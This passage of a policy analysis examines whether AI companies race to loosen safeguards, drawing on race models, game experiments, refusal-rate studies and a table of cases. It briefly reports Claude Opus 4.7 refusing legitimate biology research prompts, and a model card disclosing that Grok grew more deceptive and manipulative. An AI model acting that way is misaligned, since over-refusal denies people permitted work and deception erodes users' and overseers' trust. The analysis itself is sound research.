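Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a race might speed up development. Gan models three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

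Gan took the 18-month and 75% inputs from a published scenario, so the model does not show that they are correct. If the starting risk were 25%, a common rule would still lower it to 3.8%, but competition for the commercial prize would explain less of the difference.

Gan finds that if one lab alone slowed to the common-rule pace, its rivals would slow down only partly. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race faster and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the White House accord not to slow development either, because it requires audits but lets each company set its own speed.

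Both models fit the pledges in safety frameworks to pause reasonably well, because a pause delays a company and a catastrophe could hurt every company. They fit content rules poorly. Removing a filter for sexual images hardly speeds up work on the next AI system, and it doesn't win a company the whole market. The company might gain customers, but Gan leaves them out of the labs' payoffs.

In the race models, a disaster ruins the developers too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Sexual deepfakes mainly harm the people pictured, so a developer's self-interest is a weaker protection. However, a company can restore a content filter within days, whereas a lab that has lost its lead may never regain it.

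### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won a prize of 100.

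A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were no more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

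The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the statistical support was borderline, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another (researchers usually require less than 0.05). Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved without competition.

With a maximum risk of 10%, the game wasn't a race to the bottom, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each over nine rounds, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 27 each.

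The finding most relevant to content rules is that players tended to copy a rival's last move, because a race to the bottom would require companies to do the same. But the players risked only their own winnings and didn't have to answer to journalists, courts or employees, the groups that made Meta and OpenAI change course on sexual chat.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. With the same rules and payoffs, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time in the first five rounds, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, and people 56%.

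In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study would suggest. When its prompt described a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. Language models probably don't fully understand the game. In an audit, a smaller model recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are very weak evidence about how executives set content rules, but they do show that players with the same incentives can behave differently.

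### Whether newer models refuse less

In a race to the bottom, each company's newer models would refuse less than its older ones, and strict companies would become more like lax ones. The evidence is mixed and varies by subject.

In tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, AI models refused requests for lawful but controversial speech less often in 2025 than in 2024, with the sharpest falls at Google and Anthropic. Their think tank, The Future of Free Speech, adds that some models still use "soft moderation", steering the user towards something else without refusing. Counting refusals therefore exaggerates how open the models have become.

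Tests by SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, suggest the opposite trend for OpenAI. Its spring 2025 results showed OpenAI's models becoming more reluctant to answer political prompts over time, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site citing TechCrunch. Grok 3 answered 96.2% of all SpeechMap's prompts, compared with an average of 71.3%.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not catch up with xAI afterwards. On a later leaderboard, SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 developers for willingness to answer. Anthropic's score then fell from 42.9 to 39.3 because SpeechMap had started using a different AI model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to judge the answers.

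Mistral competes with xAI more directly on permissiveness. Its Mistral 3 Large model answered 98.1% of the prompts, just ahead of Grok 4's 98%, and Mistral later ranked first among developers. Its refusals fell only slightly, since its models had been permissive from the beginning.

xAI did respond to SpeechMap's measurements. When Grok 4 Fast scored only 77.5%, well below xAI's usual level, the company changed the system prompt and asked for a new test, in which the model scored 94.1%. A public ranking can evidently encourage a company to loosen its model, just as the AI Safety Index is supposed to encourage stricter safeguards. But the prompts concerned controversial speech, so this isn't evidence that xAI would remove a protection against deepfakes to climb a ranking.

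A company with much better safety grades than xAI may also release a model that is permissive on politics. The Oversight Board asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with relatively free speech and 34% of requests about restrictive ones, but xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyer requests, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

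*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of how models respond to harmful requests. It tested two generations of models on the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Models from Mistral and Alibaba became slightly safer, although Mistral's remained the most harmful of the four families.

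Two strict companies loosened their safeguards while two laxer ones tightened theirs, which looks like convergence. But the paper's figures are inconsistent about how large the changes were, and a different number of people rated each generation of models. The researchers tested them through their APIs and couldn't tell why the models had changed.

A smaller study, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), also found refusals disappearing. It asked models to rate the reliability of an ethnonationalist claim about human genetics. Two models refused, but in both model families the refusals faded within one version. One of these models refused 15 times in a row in one interface, while the same version gave a score every time through the programming interface.

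Anthropic became stricter about biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 research prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The change blocked more legitimate research without catching more harmful requests. A company in a general race to lower its safeguards would probably not have made that change.

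Refusal rates also depend on where a company puts its safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Claude Opus 5 on harmless prompts that look suspicious. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. If a company moves a safeguard from the model to a classifier, a test of the model alone could show fewer refusals even though users get the same result.

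### The cases and the four conditions

The next table applies the four conditions to the cases. "Looser" in the direction column means a company lowered a safeguard or offered something its rivals restricted.

| Case and date | Direction | Stated reason | Was a rival's laxity a reason? | Expected gain | Did it repeat? | Later reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta allows romantic roleplay, after August 2023 | Looser | Choice for users | Possibly | Users of a new product | No sign | Limits for teenagers from late 2024 |
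| OpenAI changes its rules on suicide, 2024 and 2025 (alleged) | Looser | Support for people in distress | No evidence | Time, from rushed testing (alleged) | No sign | Stricter version for teenagers, August 2026 |
| Four companies drop bans on military use, 2024 to 2026 | Looser | Varied | Not shown | Defence contracts | Yes | Anthropic kept two limits |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI write competitor clauses, early 2025 | Allows loosening | One company's safeguards achieve little alone | Yes | Not losing ground | Several companies had such clauses | None known |
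| OpenAI allows images of public figures, March 2025 | Looser | Users' freedom | No evidence | Unclear | No sign | None known |
| xAI launches companions and Spicy mode, summer 2025 | Looser | Fewer limits | No evidence | Users and subscribers | OpenAI planned erotica but didn't cite xAI | None known |
| xAI reduces Grok 4 Fast's refusals, 2025 | Looser | None known; followed a low score | Possibly, through the ranking | Unclear | No sign | Grok 4.20 refused more without reasoning |
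| OpenAI announces adult mode, October 2025 | Looser, planned | Treating adults as adults | No evidence | Growth, plausibly | No sign | Shelved in March 2026 |
| xAI launches one-click editing on X, December 2025 | Looser | None known | No evidence | Users (alleged by Virginia) | No sign | Blocked on X in January 2026 |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Looser | Competition, weak tests, slow governments | Yes, but no named rival | Staying at the front | Partly | Some releases paused in November |
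| OpenAI accepts the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Looser than Anthropic | Its own limits and controls | No, the rival was stricter | A contract | xAI and Google apparently accepted similar terms | More limits published later |
| xAI publishes model cards, from August 2025 | Stricter | None known | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | No card linked for Grok 4.7 |

No case clearly meets all four conditions. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge comes closest, because the company lowered a commitment, cited competitors and wanted to avoid falling behind. It is doubtful that it meets the remaining condition, repetition. The Future of Life Institute quotes a reviewer who thinks Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their competitor clauses a year before that retreat.

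By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all said they supported slowing or pausing development under some conditions. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms they could verify. No company promised to go first, which is how companies would behave in a collective action problem.

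Military use is the clearest example of several companies making the same change. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. The companies may have been reacting to each other, but they also faced the same large customer and the same national security arguments. The institute doesn't show that any of them changed its rules because a rival had.

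The evidence of a race to the bottom on sexual content is weak. A competitive motive is plausible at Meta, where product managers had seen a comparison with less cautious chatbots. OpenAI's adult mode would have been the best sign that xAI's looser rules were spreading, but OpenAI never launched it. None of the cases shows a large rival copying Grok's editing of strangers' photographs.

Some of the missing evidence may be private. A company gains little by announcing that it loosened a protection because a competitor had, and it looks better if it cites "users' freedom" instead. Lawsuits have exposed more of Meta's internal messages than of xAI's or OpenAI's. The evidence for a race to the bottom could become stronger if the suits against xAI and OpenAI produce similar documents.

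### Other reasons for looser rules

American politics also gave companies a reason to loosen their models, independent of Grok. In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to emphasise intellectual freedom. That July, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers that wanted federal customers therefore had a reason to refuse fewer political questions.

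The order can't explain all of the change, because Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released two months before it in May 2025, already answered far more of the controversial prompts than its predecessor. Companies might have anticipated the pressure. Political pressure also explains little about sexual content. The president objected to "woke" AI, but he had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two months before the order, so companies had no reason to think he wanted them to permit deepfakes.

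Correcting over-refusal explains much of the fall in refusals better than a race to the bottom does. The Future of Free Speech found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all indicated that they were trying to refuse less often or to engage with more viewpoints. The models examined in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* wrongly refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They still refused 60% to 98% of the prompts in tests of harmful requests.

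Ford and colleagues found that harmful answers increased at OpenAI and Anthropic, which should not have happened if the companies had only corrected mistakes. They may have given up some caution along with the unnecessary refusals. Models also still over-refuse on newer, more demanding tests. On one of these, the same models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* wrongly refused between 15% and 45% of harmless prompts.

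Customer demand can lead a company to loosen its rules even if its rivals stay strict. Zuckerberg's reported complaint about cautious chatbots fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a race. The two are hard to separate because a company that worries about boring its users usually also worries about losing them to rivals.

In the example with two companies, dropping the filter pays only if enough customers switch. Grok's downloads surged in January 2026, but the surge didn't last, while the stricter Gemini and Claude were growing. Some people clearly wanted what Grok offered, but apparently they were too few, or stayed too briefly, to make larger companies copy it. OpenAI's investors similarly questioned the small commercial benefit of erotica.

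Litigation mostly discourages companies from loosening safeguards. It helps explain why Meta restricted teenagers' access to its companions, and why loosening at one company did not lead to loosening at the next. But the sums are small. The $942 million that New Mexico won from Meta, mostly over social media, is about 0.5% of the company's 2025 revenue. In the example, an equivalent penalty would be about 0.2, and a company would change its decision only if the penalty were more than 7. Court orders, bad publicity and the prospect of similar suits in other states probably matter more than the money.

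### Movement towards stricter practice

Companies have also copied stricter practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework before any law required one. Law seems to have mattered more later. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

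xAI's model cards are harder to explain. The late card for Grok 4, in August 2025, followed public criticism from researchers at rival companies. xAI dated the Grok 4.1 card 17 November, the day it released that model. California's law requiring developers to publish reports on new frontier models took effect only in January 2026, so it did not yet oblige xAI to publish either card.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before xAI published the Grok 4 card, and may have encouraged xAI to prepare the material. But they mostly require documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a model, so criticism and imitation better explain why xAI made a card public.

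The imitation was only partial. In the institute's comparison of the companies' main models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described tests of whether a model could automate AI research. The Grok 4.1 card described no such tests and gave the model no overall risk level. To its credit, xAI disclosed in the card that Grok had become more deceptive and manipulative, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 didn't mention manipulation tests.

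xAI probably added separate results for child safety and self-harm in July 2026 because it was facing investigations and private lawsuits over sexualised images of children. Laws on severe risks don't require such figures, so xAI could leave them out again for Grok 4.7 without breaking those laws, whereas leaving out a report that California requires could lead to a penalty.
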